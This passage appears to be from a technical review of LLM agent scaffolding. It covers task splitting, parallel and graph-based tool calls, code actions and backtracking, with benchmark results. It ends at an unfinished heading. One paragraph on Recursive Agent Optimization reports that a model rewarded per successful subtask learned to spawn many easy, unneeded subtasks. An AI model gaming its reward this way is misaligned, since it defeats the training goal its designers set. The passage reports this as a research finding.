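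With *TaReD*, the agent decides whether to split a task before trying it, rather than after failing at it as in ADaPT. The agent first looks at which tools are available and judges whether they can complete the task directly. *TaReD* arranges the tools in a tree, from broad areas such as shopping down to single operations, and the agent opens only the branches it needs. If the task is too complex, the agent splits it into parts that match what the tools can do.

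*TaReD* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) compared the methods on difficult AppWorld tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna and a library of 457 tools. AppWorld groups similar tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only if it succeeds at every task in it.

| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 29.3 | 16 |
| ADaPT | 46.7 | 22 |
| ReAct | 51.3 | 26 |
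| TaReD with preselected tools | 51.3 | 32 |
| TaReD | 69.3 | 48 |

Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had 150 tasks, so the gap between ADaPT and ReAct may be due to chance. But ADaPT no longer has the large lead it had in 2023. Mao and colleagues explain that ADaPT can fail when passing results from one subtask to another, which ReAct never has to do.

ReAct, ADaPT and Plan-and-Solve could use only a small set of tools chosen in advance, which sometimes left out a necessary one. Under the same restriction, TaReD completed exactly as many tasks as ReAct, so recursive splitting alone didn't help it complete more. Letting TaReD look up missing tools raised its score to 58.7%, and the tool tree raised it to 69.3%.

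A model can also learn when to split. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, an agent can call a function that starts a copy of itself on a subtask, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Each copy receives this reward:

reward = own success + λ × share of its direct subtasks that succeeded

λ sets the size of the bonus for useful delegation. The bonus depends on the share of subtasks that succeed. When it depended on the number of successful subtasks instead, the model learned to start many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell.

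Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a harder version of TextCraft. They set λ to zero there because the model already delegated often enough. The training recipes had four to six levels. On recipes with seven to nine levels, the recursive agent succeeded in 88% of tasks, compared with 20% for an agent trained without delegation. The context window was large enough for both agents. The gap was smaller on easier recipes, at 98% against 87% for four to six levels and 100% against 97% for two or three.

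The game checks whether each copy has crafted its item, so this training doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement. In a shorter experiment, agents trained with these separate checks reached 89%, while agents whose copies were rewarded only when the whole task succeeded reached 79%. Web research has no such check, so Gandhi and colleagues had to use another language model as the judge. The recursive agent answered 40% of 50 research questions, compared with 24% for the single agent, but took 18 times as long on the questions that both answered.

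### How deep should the splitting go?

The best depth depends on the task and the model. On one Robotouille recipe that takes at least 23 steps, ReCAP succeeded in 0% of runs with two levels, 10% with three, 60% with four, and 80% with no limit. With too few levels, the model had to choose actions for subtasks that were still too broad.

On other tasks, more depth makes results worse. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested Recursive Language Models, a method in which a model stores a long text outside its context and calls itself on parts of that text.

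| Task and model | No recursion (%) | One level (%) | Two levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one phrase, DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Find one phrase, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Combine facts from the whole text, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Combine facts from the whole text, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Recursion helped only where the model had failed without it. That gain is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek had found correct answers without recursion but had given them in the wrong format. Each result comes from one run on 20 questions, so the differences between one and two levels of recursion are mostly too small to trust. The increase in time is much clearer, as DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase without recursion, 89 seconds with one level and 345 seconds with two.

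*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a single agent that manages its context well, for example by summarising it, can solve every class of problems that recursion with a fixed maximum depth can solve. Recursion has an advantage in principle only if the depth can grow with the size of the problem. ADaPT's limit of three or four levels is fixed, so its gains with GPT-3.5 must have come from making tasks easier for a weak model, not from making new kinds of task solvable.

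## What happens when steps depend on each other or could run at once?

An agent that makes one tool call at a time handles a chain of dependent steps well. When a task has independent parts, the agent wastes time by finishing one before starting the next, and its running text is the only record of which parts are unfinished. A dependency graph shows which subtasks need the results of others, so the scaffold can run the rest at the same time. In experiments from 2023, agents with such graphs were about two to four times as fast as ReAct. Models have since learned to request several tool calls at once and to write programs that call tools, and graphs no longer have a consistent advantage.

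### Chains and forks

HotpotQA contains some questions whose searches depend on each other and others whose searches could run at once. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The agent has to find the actress's name before it can look up her career, so no scaffold could start the second search before the first has finished. Another question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The two searches are independent, but a ReAct agent searches for Derrickson, reads the article, writes a thought and only then searches for Wood.

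Forks also make the context harder to use. The context lists thoughts, calls and results in the order they happened, with no separate record of which parts of the task are finished or which earlier result a later step needs. Before each call, the model has to infer this from the text, so it can overlook a part or do it twice. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly criticizes sequential traces for representing the flow of data poorly and ruling out parallel work.

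Some steps are run in a particular order only out of habit. *ParaAgent* (2026) separates hard dependencies, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, from soft ones, where the order can vary. It used language models to classify pairs of tools from a library of 50,011 and found 147,503 dependencies, of which only 29% were hard.

### How LLMCompiler builds and runs a graph

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, borrowed an idea from compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor and work out which instructions can run at the same time. Their system, LLMCompiler, has a planner, a dispatcher and an executor. They illustrate it with the question of how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The plan looks roughly like this:

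```
$1 = search("Microsoft market cap")
$2 = search("Apple market cap")
$3 = math("$2 / $1")
$4 = finish()
```

The planner, a language model, writes all four lines in one call. In the third line, $1 and $2 are placeholders like those in ReWOO. They also define the graph, in which the calculation depends on both searches and the searches depend on nothing. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no task can depend on itself, directly or through other tasks, because two tasks that needed each other's results would wait forever.

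The dispatcher is an ordinary program. In outline, it works like this:

```
while the plan has unfinished tasks:
    for each waiting task whose inputs are ready:
        replace its placeholders with the results
        send it to the executor
    wait until a running task finishes
```

Here it sends both searches to the executor immediately. When both have returned, it puts the two market values into the calculation and sends that too. The executor runs each task it receives with the right tool, without waiting for other tasks to finish. ReWOO, by contrast, makes its calls one after the other.

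The finish line triggers another model call, which uses the results to produce either an answer or a request for a new plan. If the calculation gives 1.2, the answer is that Microsoft's value would have to rise by more than 20%.

Replanning handles branches that can't be planned in advance. Kim and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers. One model call proposes partial solutions, such as 7 − 4 = 3, and another rates them. Each round depends on which proposals survive the last one, so the planner plans one round at a time, but the proposals within a round run in parallel. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved 75% of the games and took 84 seconds, while a sequential version of the same search solved 74% and took 241 seconds.

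### How much time can a graph save?

Suppose that every model call takes 3 seconds and every tool call 2 seconds. For the question about market values, ReAct calls the model before each of its three tool calls and once more to answer:

3 × (3 + 2) + 3 = 18 seconds

LLMCompiler calls the planner, runs the two searches together, does the calculation and calls the model for the answer:

3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 seconds

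Only 2 of the 8 seconds saved come from running the searches at the same time. The other 6 come from making two model calls instead of four.

Many models can now request several tool calls at once without writing a graph. *W&D* (2026) describes this as one thought followed by several calls. The scaffold runs the calls in parallel and returns all the results before the model writes again. For the market values, the agent would request both searches in one turn and the calculation in the next, which takes 2 × (3 + 2) + 3 = 13 seconds.

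In general, let n be the number of tool calls, d the number of calls in the longest chain of dependent ones, m the time for a model call and t the time for a tool call. The total times are:

- n(m + t) + m for one call at a time
- d(m + t) + m for parallel calls
- 2m + dt for a graph that needs no replanning

| Task | One at a time (s) | Parallel calls (s) | Graph (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three calls in a chain | 18 | 18 | 12 |
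| Market values: two searches, one calculation | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Health spending: four searches, two sums, one comparison | 38 | 18 | 12 |

The last row is based on another of Kim and colleagues' examples, which compares Florida's and New York's total health spending across the public and private sectors. The graph has an advantage over the simple chain only if the planner can write every call in advance. It saves nothing if the model must read each result before deciding what to do next.

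Tool calls can take different amounts of time, so the general rule concerns the slowest path through the graph:

tool time ≥ the largest total time along any chain of dependent calls

A scaffold reaches this limit if it can start each task as soon as that task is ready. If the Apple search took 6 seconds instead of 2, the run would take 14 seconds, however quickly the Microsoft search finished.

Running tools in parallel doesn't shorten planning or answering. In a test with eight independent searches per question, LLMCompiler was only 3.7 times as fast as ReAct. Planning took 1.88 seconds and answering took 1.62, together more than half of the 5.47-second total. LLMCompiler also had to wait for the slowest search, which took nearly twice as long as the average one. It reduces the delay by starting each task as soon as the planner has written it, rather than waiting for the full plan. On questions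 with slower tools, this cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds.

### Results from 2023

Kim and colleagues used three sets of questions. The HotpotQA questions compare two things. The film questions ask which of four films is most similar to four others, so the agent should look up all eight. ParallelQA, which they created, has 113 questions that require both searches and arithmetic. These are the results with GPT-3.5 for the first two sets and GPT-4 Turbo for ParallelQA:

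| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy (%) | Films, accuracy (%) | ParallelQA, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.5 | 68.6 | 89.1 |
| ReAct with corrective prompts | 62.5 | 72.5 | – |
| OpenAI's parallel calls | 62.1 | 77.0 | 87.3 |
| LLMCompiler | 62.0 | 77.1 | 89.4 |
| LLMCompiler's speedup over ReAct | 1.8 times | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |

LLMCompiler also cost 3.4 to 6.7 times less than ReAct. Its accuracy was clearly higher only on the film questions, where OpenAI's parallel calls did equally well without a graph, so that gain seems to come from requesting all the searches together. With Llama 2, an open model without built-in parallel calls, LLMCompiler raised accuracy on ParallelQA from ReAct's 59.6% to 68.1%, its largest gain over ReAct.

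The planner made few mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo gave 36 wrong answers in three runs of ParallelQA, and only three of them came from a faulty graph. Most of the others came from the tools, for example when the calculator mishandled a unit conversion.

In WebShop, LLMCompiler opened all ten products a search returned and compared them before buying. With GPT-4, it succeeded in 55.6% of 500 tasks and took 27 seconds, compared with 35.2% and 20 seconds for ReAct. Kim and colleagues observed that ReAct tended to buy before it had seen enough. The gain comes from looking at more products, which a sequential agent could also do, though more slowly.

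### Stopping early and repeating calls

Stopping early is one of two failures that explain most of ReAct's lower accuracy. On about 85% of the film questions, it answered before looking up all eight films. The fewer films it looked up, the less accurate its answers were. LLMCompiler completed all eight searches in 99% of cases because its plan already included them.

The other failure was repeating calls, which Yao and colleagues had already seen in 2022. With Llama 2, ReAct made more than four calls on about 10% of the HotpotQA comparison questions, although two should have been enough. It answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly, while LLMCompiler answered around 50% correctly. An extra call sometimes helped. On fewer than 3% of the comparison questions, ReAct made exactly three calls, often to retry a failed search under another name, and it did better than LLMCompiler on those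 questions.

Kim and colleagues tested whether better instructions would solve these problems by adding prompts that told ReAct not to repeat calls or stop early. With GPT-3.5, the prompts closed just under half the accuracy gap on the film questions. With Llama 2, accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%, while LLMCompiler reached 77.8%. The instructions made the agent search for more films, but it still had to keep count itself.

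A newer model can also stop too soon. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, asked a ReAct agent based on GPT-4.1 for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun. The agent ran one search, which hit a usage limit, and then estimated the distance from memory.

### When does a graph overtake parallel ReAct?

LLMCompiler can replan only after the whole graph has finished. KAIJU can change the graph during execution. If a task fails, a small planning call adds a replacement, such as the same search with different words. KAIJU also has three modes for checking results. In Reflect mode, a model checks them after each wave of parallel tasks. In nReflect mode, it checks them after a fixed number of tasks. In Orchestrator mode, it checks each result individually.

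Guerin and Guerin compared all three with a ReAct agent that could make parallel calls, using ten queries at each of four levels of difficulty. The hardest queries were computational and required current astronomical data and several calculations.

| Queries | Reflect (s) | nReflect (s) | Orchestrator (s) | Parallel ReAct (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Targeted | 14.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.3 |
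| Complex | 18.9 | 9.5 | 33.5 | 28.9 |
| Computational | 30.7 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 43.7 |

How complex a query must be before KAIJU's graph is faster than ReAct depends on how often a model checks the results. The nReflect mode was faster than ReAct at the targeted level and above, Reflect was faster at the complex level and above, and Orchestrator was slower at every level. On simple queries, planning took more time than it saved. ReAct failed to complete two of the ten computational queries, while KAIJU completed all ten in every mode.

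Part of KAIJU's speed came from checking results with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, while ReAct used GPT-4.1 for everything. The experiment can't show how much of the difference in speed comes from the graph. Guerin and Guerin also tested accuracy on 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. KAIJU in Reflect mode answered 20 correctly and ReAct 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

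One KAIJU example shows why checking matters. The agent had to inspect a computer's disk, network ports, code folders and settings, and search for known security flaws in the core of its operating system. For that search, it first had to find the system's version. KAIJU's first plan contained only one task, but it added the missing ones during later checks and finished in 42 seconds, compared with 65 for ReAct.

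### Training a model to write graphs

LLMCompiler and KAIJU rely on prompts, but in *GAP*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the graph. They first trained it on about 7,000 examples generated with GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

In one example, the task is to find the populations of the capitals of France and Germany. The model writes four searches and sorts them into two levels. The first level contains the searches for the two capitals, and the second contains the searches for the populations of Paris and Berlin. The searches in a level run at once, and the next level starts when they have all finished.

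Levels are simple to schedule but can cause unnecessary waiting. Suppose finding the French capital takes 1 second and finding the German capital takes 4, while finding the population of Paris takes 4 seconds and that of Berlin takes 1. Running level by level takes 4 + 4 = 8 seconds. A dispatcher like LLMCompiler's would start the search for Paris's population after 1 second and finish everything in 5.

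On four sets of questions that require several steps, GAP averaged 0.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier model of the same size, AFM-RL-3B. The efficiency gain was larger, with GAP needing 1.78 turns per question on HotpotQA instead of 2.27 and taking 32% less time. The two models had different training data, so the graph may not explain the whole difference.

### A case where parallel ReAct did better

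*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compared the two approaches on simulated business tasks at the software company SAP. The tools were specialist agents for areas such as finance or procurement, which the researchers simulated with language models. One system wrote a dependency graph and could replan, while the other was a ReAct agent that could call several specialists at once. A language model judged how much of the expected answer each response contained.

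| Task, with 200 specialists available | Graph (%) | Parallel ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (one to three specialists needed) | 36 | 54 |
| Parallel (independent parts) | 52 | 52 |
| Complex (dependent and independent parts) | 73 | 82 |
| Failure (incomplete or ambiguous replies) | 32 | 59 |

The graph system had no advantage even on tasks with independent parts. It called fewer unnecessary specialists, but ReAct often found more of the necessary ones. Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest that the graph system's performance suffered because it had to choose among so many specialists again each time it replanned.

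These results have margins of error of about 11 to 30 points. The systems also differed in how they found specialists and recovered from failures, so Dhanyamraju and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the graph alone. The scores measured completeness but not speed, and speed is the main benefit of running tasks in parallel.

*Gaia2* (2026) tested parallel calls with three models on simulated tasks and found that they saved a lot of time. Tasks with tight time limits were still difficult, mainly because the models planned poorly around time.

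### Writing the action as a program

A third approach lets the model write a short program that calls the tools. For the market values, it could write:

```
microsoft = market_value("Microsoft")
apple = market_value("Apple")
if microsoft > apple:
    print("Microsoft is already ahead")
else:
    print(apple / microsoft - 1)
```

The variables carry results from one step to the next, as placeholders do in a graph. The "if" statement adds a conditional branch, and the model writes both outcomes before it knows which will apply. With the same illustrative times as before, the program takes 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 seconds. It would take 8 seconds if it ran both lookups at once, but Python does this only when the code explicitly specifies it.

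In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) called this method CodeAct. The agent still works in a loop, writing a program, reading the output or error message, and writing another program if necessary. The researchers compared code with tool calls written as plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. On 82 tasks that required several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns with code. Code did best or tied for best with 12 of the 17 models.

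Code had less of an advantage when each task required only one call. This suggests that much of its benefit comes from combining calls, although familiarity may also help, since models are trained on a lot of ordinary code.

Several companies now offer this method. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* introduced Cloudflare's version in 2025, which presents tools to the model as TypeScript functions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how Claude writes a Python program that pauses at each tool call until the result arrives. Only the program's final output enters the model's context. For example, the program can check the expenses of 20 employees and return only the names of those who exceeded their budgets. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a version that runs JavaScript without direct internet access, so programs can reach other systems only through the permitted tools.

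In Anthropic's own tests, programs reduced input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On customer service tasks with only one or two sequential calls per turn, programs left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%.

### Does code work better with newer models?

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON for calling tools, using 309 tasks and 14 models. Code did at least as well as JSON with 11 of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both. The three exceptions were older OpenAI models whose programs often didn't run because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. One of them, GPT-4o, fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with code.

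Code was especially useful for making many independent calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 reliably wrote up to 70 calls in one turn, but when asked for 100 it never wrote them all. With code it always did, since a loop over 100 items is no longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol managed all 100 calls even with JSON.

The tools in this test only returned their inputs, so the results show whether the models requested the right calls, but not whether their programs handled real tool outputs correctly. In the tests with chains of calls, the model had to work out the intermediate values itself.

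### What each method cannot express

Suppose an agent has to list a company's suppliers, look up each one's credit rating and read the news about any supplier with a poor rating. Each method runs into a different limit:

- **One call at a time:** the agent can adapt after every result but can't do two lookups at once. Only the running text shows which suppliers it still has to check.
- **Parallel calls:** the agent can request all the ratings in one turn, but no call can use the result of another call in the same turn. The news search for one supplier has to wait until every rating has arrived.
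- **A fixed graph:** the planner can't write a separate task for each supplier before it knows how many there are, and an acyclic graph can't contain a loop. LLMCompiler would have to get the list first and then replan.
- **A program:** a loop can handle any number of suppliers, and an "if" statement can select the poor ratings. But the program can test only conditions that the model has put into code. It can compare a rating with a threshold, while deciding whether a news story is worrying requires a language model to read it.

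Placeholders also miss some dependencies, because they record only the values that pass from one task to another. If one task renames a file and another copies it, neither needs the other's output, so LLMCompiler could run them at the same time and the copy might fail. KAIJU's planner can require one task to finish before another even when no value passes between them.

Conditions set in advance work best when there are few. Ten yes-or-no questions can have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of answers. A program can often treat many of these alike, but the model still has to foresee which differences matter. Kim and colleagues suggest writing simple branches into the plan and replanning for more complex ones. OpenAI recommends programs when code can work out later calls from earlier results, and direct tool calls when the model needs to judge each result or a person has to approve an action.

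## When does an agent need to go back to an earlier step?

An agent needs to go back when a new result shows that an earlier step failed or that its outcome no longer holds. A ReAct agent can return to any earlier subtask, but nothing in its loop prompts it to do so or records that it has. In a 2026 comparison using a small model, agents that could move from any subtask to any other completed far more household chores than ReAct, but fewer crafting tasks. Another test in the study suggests that most of the household gain came from dividing up the chores, not from going back.

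### Retry, restart or return

When a step fails, an agent can retry it, which helps if the fault was temporary. It can also restart the whole task or return to an earlier subtask. For example, a cook whose oven does not heat can switch it on again, throw away the sauce and start the meal again, or go back to the choice of recipe.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 15 and notices at step 20 that something is wrong. Retrying step 20 takes one step but leaves the mistake in place. Restarting means repeating all 20 steps. Returning to step 15 means repeating only six, but the agent has to work out that the mistake was at step 15 and which later results still hold.

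ReAct leaves the model to decide when to go back to an earlier step. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang et al., 2026) points out that ReAct's context records what happened, but not which goal the agent is pursuing, how that goal serves the task, or where to resume after repeated failures.

### Restarting with notes

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents restart a failed task with written advice from earlier attempts. In ALFWorld, the method works roughly like this:

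```
notes = empty
for trial = 1 to 12:
    reset the environment
    trajectory = actor(task, last 3 notes)
    if the task is complete:
        stop
    notes = notes + reflection(trajectory)
```

The actor is a ReAct agent, and an evaluator decides when an attempt has gone wrong. In ALFWorld, the evaluator can be a simple rule that ends the attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same response, or takes more than 30 actions. A language model then reads the failed trajectory and writes a note about what to do differently.

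Reflexion with GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 games within 12 trials. A ReAct agent that restarted without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and ended about 22 percentage points lower. In a common failure, the agent acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, without going back to find the mistake. Reflexion's notes eliminated almost all of these cases.

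The result counts a game as completed if any of the 12 trials succeeded, so it isn't comparable with success rates for a single attempt. Reflexion also had help that isn't available in many real tasks. The scaffold could reset the household, and in the HotpotQA tests it checked each answer against the stored answer before deciding whether to try again.

A note about a mistake is useful only if it leads the agent to avoid repeating it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested language models on an open-ended task and found that reflection improved their results overall, but that the models still repeated their original kind of failure in 85% of 567 attempts after reflecting.

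### Connecting every subtask to every other

Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do better when the scaffold explicitly allows them to return to any subtask. Their system has three roles:

- The planner divides the task into subtasks and writes a rule for moving from each one to each of the others, such as going back to the "execute" subtask if a check fails.
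- The executors carry out the subtasks with tools. Each has a limited number of tool calls before it must hand over.
- The router reads what the executor has done, updates a running summary and uses the rules to choose the next subtask.

If the current subtask is i, a router with a fully connected graph can choose any subtask, including i again. The comparison system uses a dependency graph with local retry, so its router can choose only from

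{i} ∪ successors(i) ∪ {stop}

where successors(i) are the subtasks that the dependency graph allows next. It can repeat the current subtask or move forward, but never return to an earlier one.

A fully connected graph with n subtasks needs n² rules, including one for repeating each subtask. Five subtasks need 25 rules, and the router reads five of them at a time. The researchers tested a task-specific graph, which the planner wrote anew for every task, and a reusable graph, which it wrote once for each benchmark.

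In the main experiment, every role used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each method ran with three random seeds. The total budget was 30, 50 and 100 tool calls for TextCraft recipes of depth 2, 3 and 4, respectively, 75 for ALFWorld, and 20 for Finance-Agent, a set of questions that require searching the web and company filings. ReAct had the same total budgets but no planner or router.

| Benchmark (test tasks) | ReAct (%) | Dependency graph with retry (%) | Connected, task-specific (%) | Connected, reusable (%) |
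|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 (203) | 94.3 | 88.0 | 85.2 | 93.9 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 (82) | 82.5 | 61.0 | 50.4 | 71.5 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 (11) | 45.5 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 36.4 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 33.8 | 44.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| Finance-Agent (35) | 12.4 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

At depth 4, ReAct's lead over the reusable graph is one task out of 11, which is too small to mean much. The Finance-Agent scores are also too close to rank the methods. The contrast between TextCraft at depth 3 and ALFWorld is much larger.

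On ALFWorld, the connected graphs' successful runs took 29 to 30 tool calls on average, compared with 13 for ReAct. Some of those runs may have been on harder games that ReAct never completed, but even on games that both methods won, the graphs used nearly four times as many tokens.

### Why does the ranking reverse?

In TextCraft, the agent can check its inventory at any time, and the recipes determine most of the order of the steps, so once the agent has found that order, it mainly has to follow it. Each handover gives the router another chance to choose the wrong subtask and uses tokens without making progress on the item. Going back also doesn't help if the executor can't work out what is missing. In one failed run, the agent had to make polished granite from granite. It made diorite, an ingredient of granite, but never made the granite. The router kept switching between working out the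 materials and collecting them until the budget of 50 calls ran out.

The results differ sharply from those of 2023, when ADaPT completed 52% of TextCraft tasks with GPT-3.5 and ReAct completed only 19%. By 2026, even a small model using ReAct could keep track of most recipes, so there were fewer failures to fix by dividing tasks into subtasks. The two studies also used different tools and budgets, so model strength may not explain the whole change.

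In ALFWorld, the agent isn't told where objects are and may have to repeat a search that seemed finished. In one game it had to put a pencil on a shelf, but kept picking the pencil up and putting it back on the desk. The router detected the loop and moved on to the placing subtask, but the executor started moving a keychain instead. The router then returned to the subtask of finding the pencil, and the agent completed the game.

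An agent can also get stuck returning to earlier steps. When the agent had to put a clean egg in the microwave, the planner wrote subtasks for finding, taking and placing a "clean egg", although no egg was clean yet. The agent put the unwashed egg in the microwave, took it out and washed it, then repeatedly put it back in the sink. By the time the router chose to place the clean egg in the microwave, the agent had used all 75 tool calls.

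In Finance-Agent, going back helps only if the agent then finds better evidence or uses it correctly. In two attempts at each of 35 questions, a stronger executor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly 16 times with ReAct and 12 times with the reusable graph. The graph used up its tool budget in 44% of runs, and ReAct did in 11%.

### How much of the gain came from going back?

Gharzeddine and Saab interpret the ALFWorld results as evidence that agents benefit from being able to return to earlier subtasks. But their agent completed 52.2% of the games even with a dependency graph that allowed neither returns nor retries. That is 18 percentage points more than ReAct and only 4 to 6 points less than with the connected graphs, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over ReAct therefore seems to come from dividing the task into subtasks, or from the router's running summary.

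In ALFWorld, retries lowered the dependency graph's success rate from 52.2% to 44.3%, possibly because the router spent too many calls on a subtask that was making no progress. In TextCraft, retries raised the success rate at depth 3 from 17.9% to 61.0%, because an agent that moves on without a necessary ingredient can't complete the next recipe.

Even a graph without returns between subtasks allows some backtracking within a subtask. An ALFWorld executor can make up to 15 tool calls per subtask, and it can use them to go back to a cabinet or put down an object it picked up by mistake. The experiment therefore shows only the effect of returns between subtasks.

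### What if the router chooses badly?

To test how well the connected graphs cope with bad routing, Gharzeddine and Saab overrode the router half the time and sent the agent to a different subtask chosen at random. In this experiment the planner also received summaries of earlier successes, except at depth 4 of TextCraft, so the results with normal routing differ from those in the main experiment.

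| Benchmark | Reusable graph, normal (%) | Reusable graph, disrupted (%) | Task-specific graph, normal (%) | Task-specific graph, disrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 93.8 | 90.1 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 19.5 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 18.2 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | 65.7 | about 51 | 71.9 | about 62 |

Disrupting the router's choices in TextCraft reduced the reusable graph's performance only a little. The graph may recover well from wrong turns, or the router's choices may hardly matter. At depth 2, successful runs with this graph visited only 1.3 subtasks on average, so there were few choices to disrupt. The executors also had all the tools, so an agent sent to the wrong subtask could still do useful work.

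The task-specific graph did much worse after random moves in TextCraft. Gharzeddine and Saab suggest that its narrowly worded rules become unreliable once the agent leaves the expected path. In ALFWorld, both graphs kept most of their success, and the task-specific graph lost less than the other.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

Gharzeddine and Saab chose a weak model because a strong agent may leave little room for a better scaffold to help. Their appendix includes runs that can be used to check this, in which gpt-5-mini replaced gpt-4o-mini as the executor and router, while gpt-4o-mini remained the planner.

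| Benchmark | Reusable, gpt-4o-mini (%) | Reusable, gpt-5-mini (%) | Task-specific, gpt-4o-mini (%) | Task-specific, gpt-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 69.5 | 100 | 57.3 | 79.7 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 48.5 | 100 | 18.2 | 78.8 |
| ALFWorld | 65.7 | 91.5 | 71.9 | 85.8 |
| Finance-Agent | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 30.5 |

Changing the model improved the ALFWorld results by 14 to 26 points, while switching between the two graphs changed them by only about 6 points with either model.

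The paper lists no success rates for ReAct with gpt-5-mini, but its token counts give some evidence of which tasks ReAct completed. In TextCraft, the reusable graph's average token use is the same for all the tasks it completed as for those that ReAct also completed. Since the graph completed every task, this suggests that ReAct completed each of them at least once too. At depth 3, ReAct used about 61,000 tokens per task, a third of the graph's 181,000. For ALFWorld, the same comparison suggests that the graph completed every game that ReAct did and some others, but it used twice as many tokens.

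An explicit structure may still help stronger models with household chores. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) gives agents graphs of how to carry out a task. In its tests of four models on ALFWorld, ReAct completed between 26% and 95% of the games, depending on the model, and the graphs added 5 to 13 percentage points for each. The best model reached 100% with the graphs, so ALFWorld can no longer measure further improvements to that model's scaffold.

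### Keeping a stack of goals

The Verify-Backtrack Loop adds to ReAct a stack of unfinished goals rather than a full graph. The original task is at the bottom and the current goal is on top. The model checks whether the current goal still serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. It does this when a goal becomes current, after a failure, and after an important change in the environment.

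If a prerequisite is missing, the scaffold adds it to the top of the stack of goals. If the current goal no longer serves the task, the scaffold removes it and returns to the one below. After two failures in a row, the model diagnoses the cause, and the scaffold retries, adds a prerequisite or goes back. Going back changes the plan but doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, so the agent has to plan from the current situation.

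In one AppWorld task, the agent had to settle dinner expenses through a payment app, but the app rejected its requests because the agent had not logged in. A ReAct agent alternated between unauthorised requests, badly formatted login attempts and documentation searches until it ran out of steps. With the new scaffold, the first rejection led the agent to put a login step at the top of the stack, and it then completed the payments.

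Liu and colleagues compared the method with ReAct on difficult AppWorld tasks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments:

| Model | AppWorld, ReAct (%) | AppWorld, stack (%) | ALFWorld, ReAct (%) | ALFWorld, stack (%) | ScienceWorld, ReAct (%) | ScienceWorld, stack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 30.7 | 81.3 | 87.3 | 33.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 31.7 | 85.1 | 94.8 | 50.7 | 57.4 |
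| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 57.8 | 71.6 |

The weakest model gained most in AppWorld, while GPT-4o's gain of 1.4 points there could be chance. In ALFWorld, by contrast, Qwen gained least.

Agents needed to add a missing step much more often than to go back. On the difficult AppWorld tasks, the scaffold added a prerequisite in 65% to 94% of runs, depending on the model, but returned to an earlier goal in only 8% to 27%.

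A stack can also lower performance if nothing keeps it accurate. Without the checks on each goal, Qwen's ALFWorld score fell to 76.1%, below the 81.3% it reached with plain ReAct. The checks also require extra tokens. With Qwen, the method used twice as many tokens as ReAct per difficult AppWorld task, but 44% fewer per task solved. In ScienceWorld, it used 71% more per task solved.

### Undoing the actions themselves

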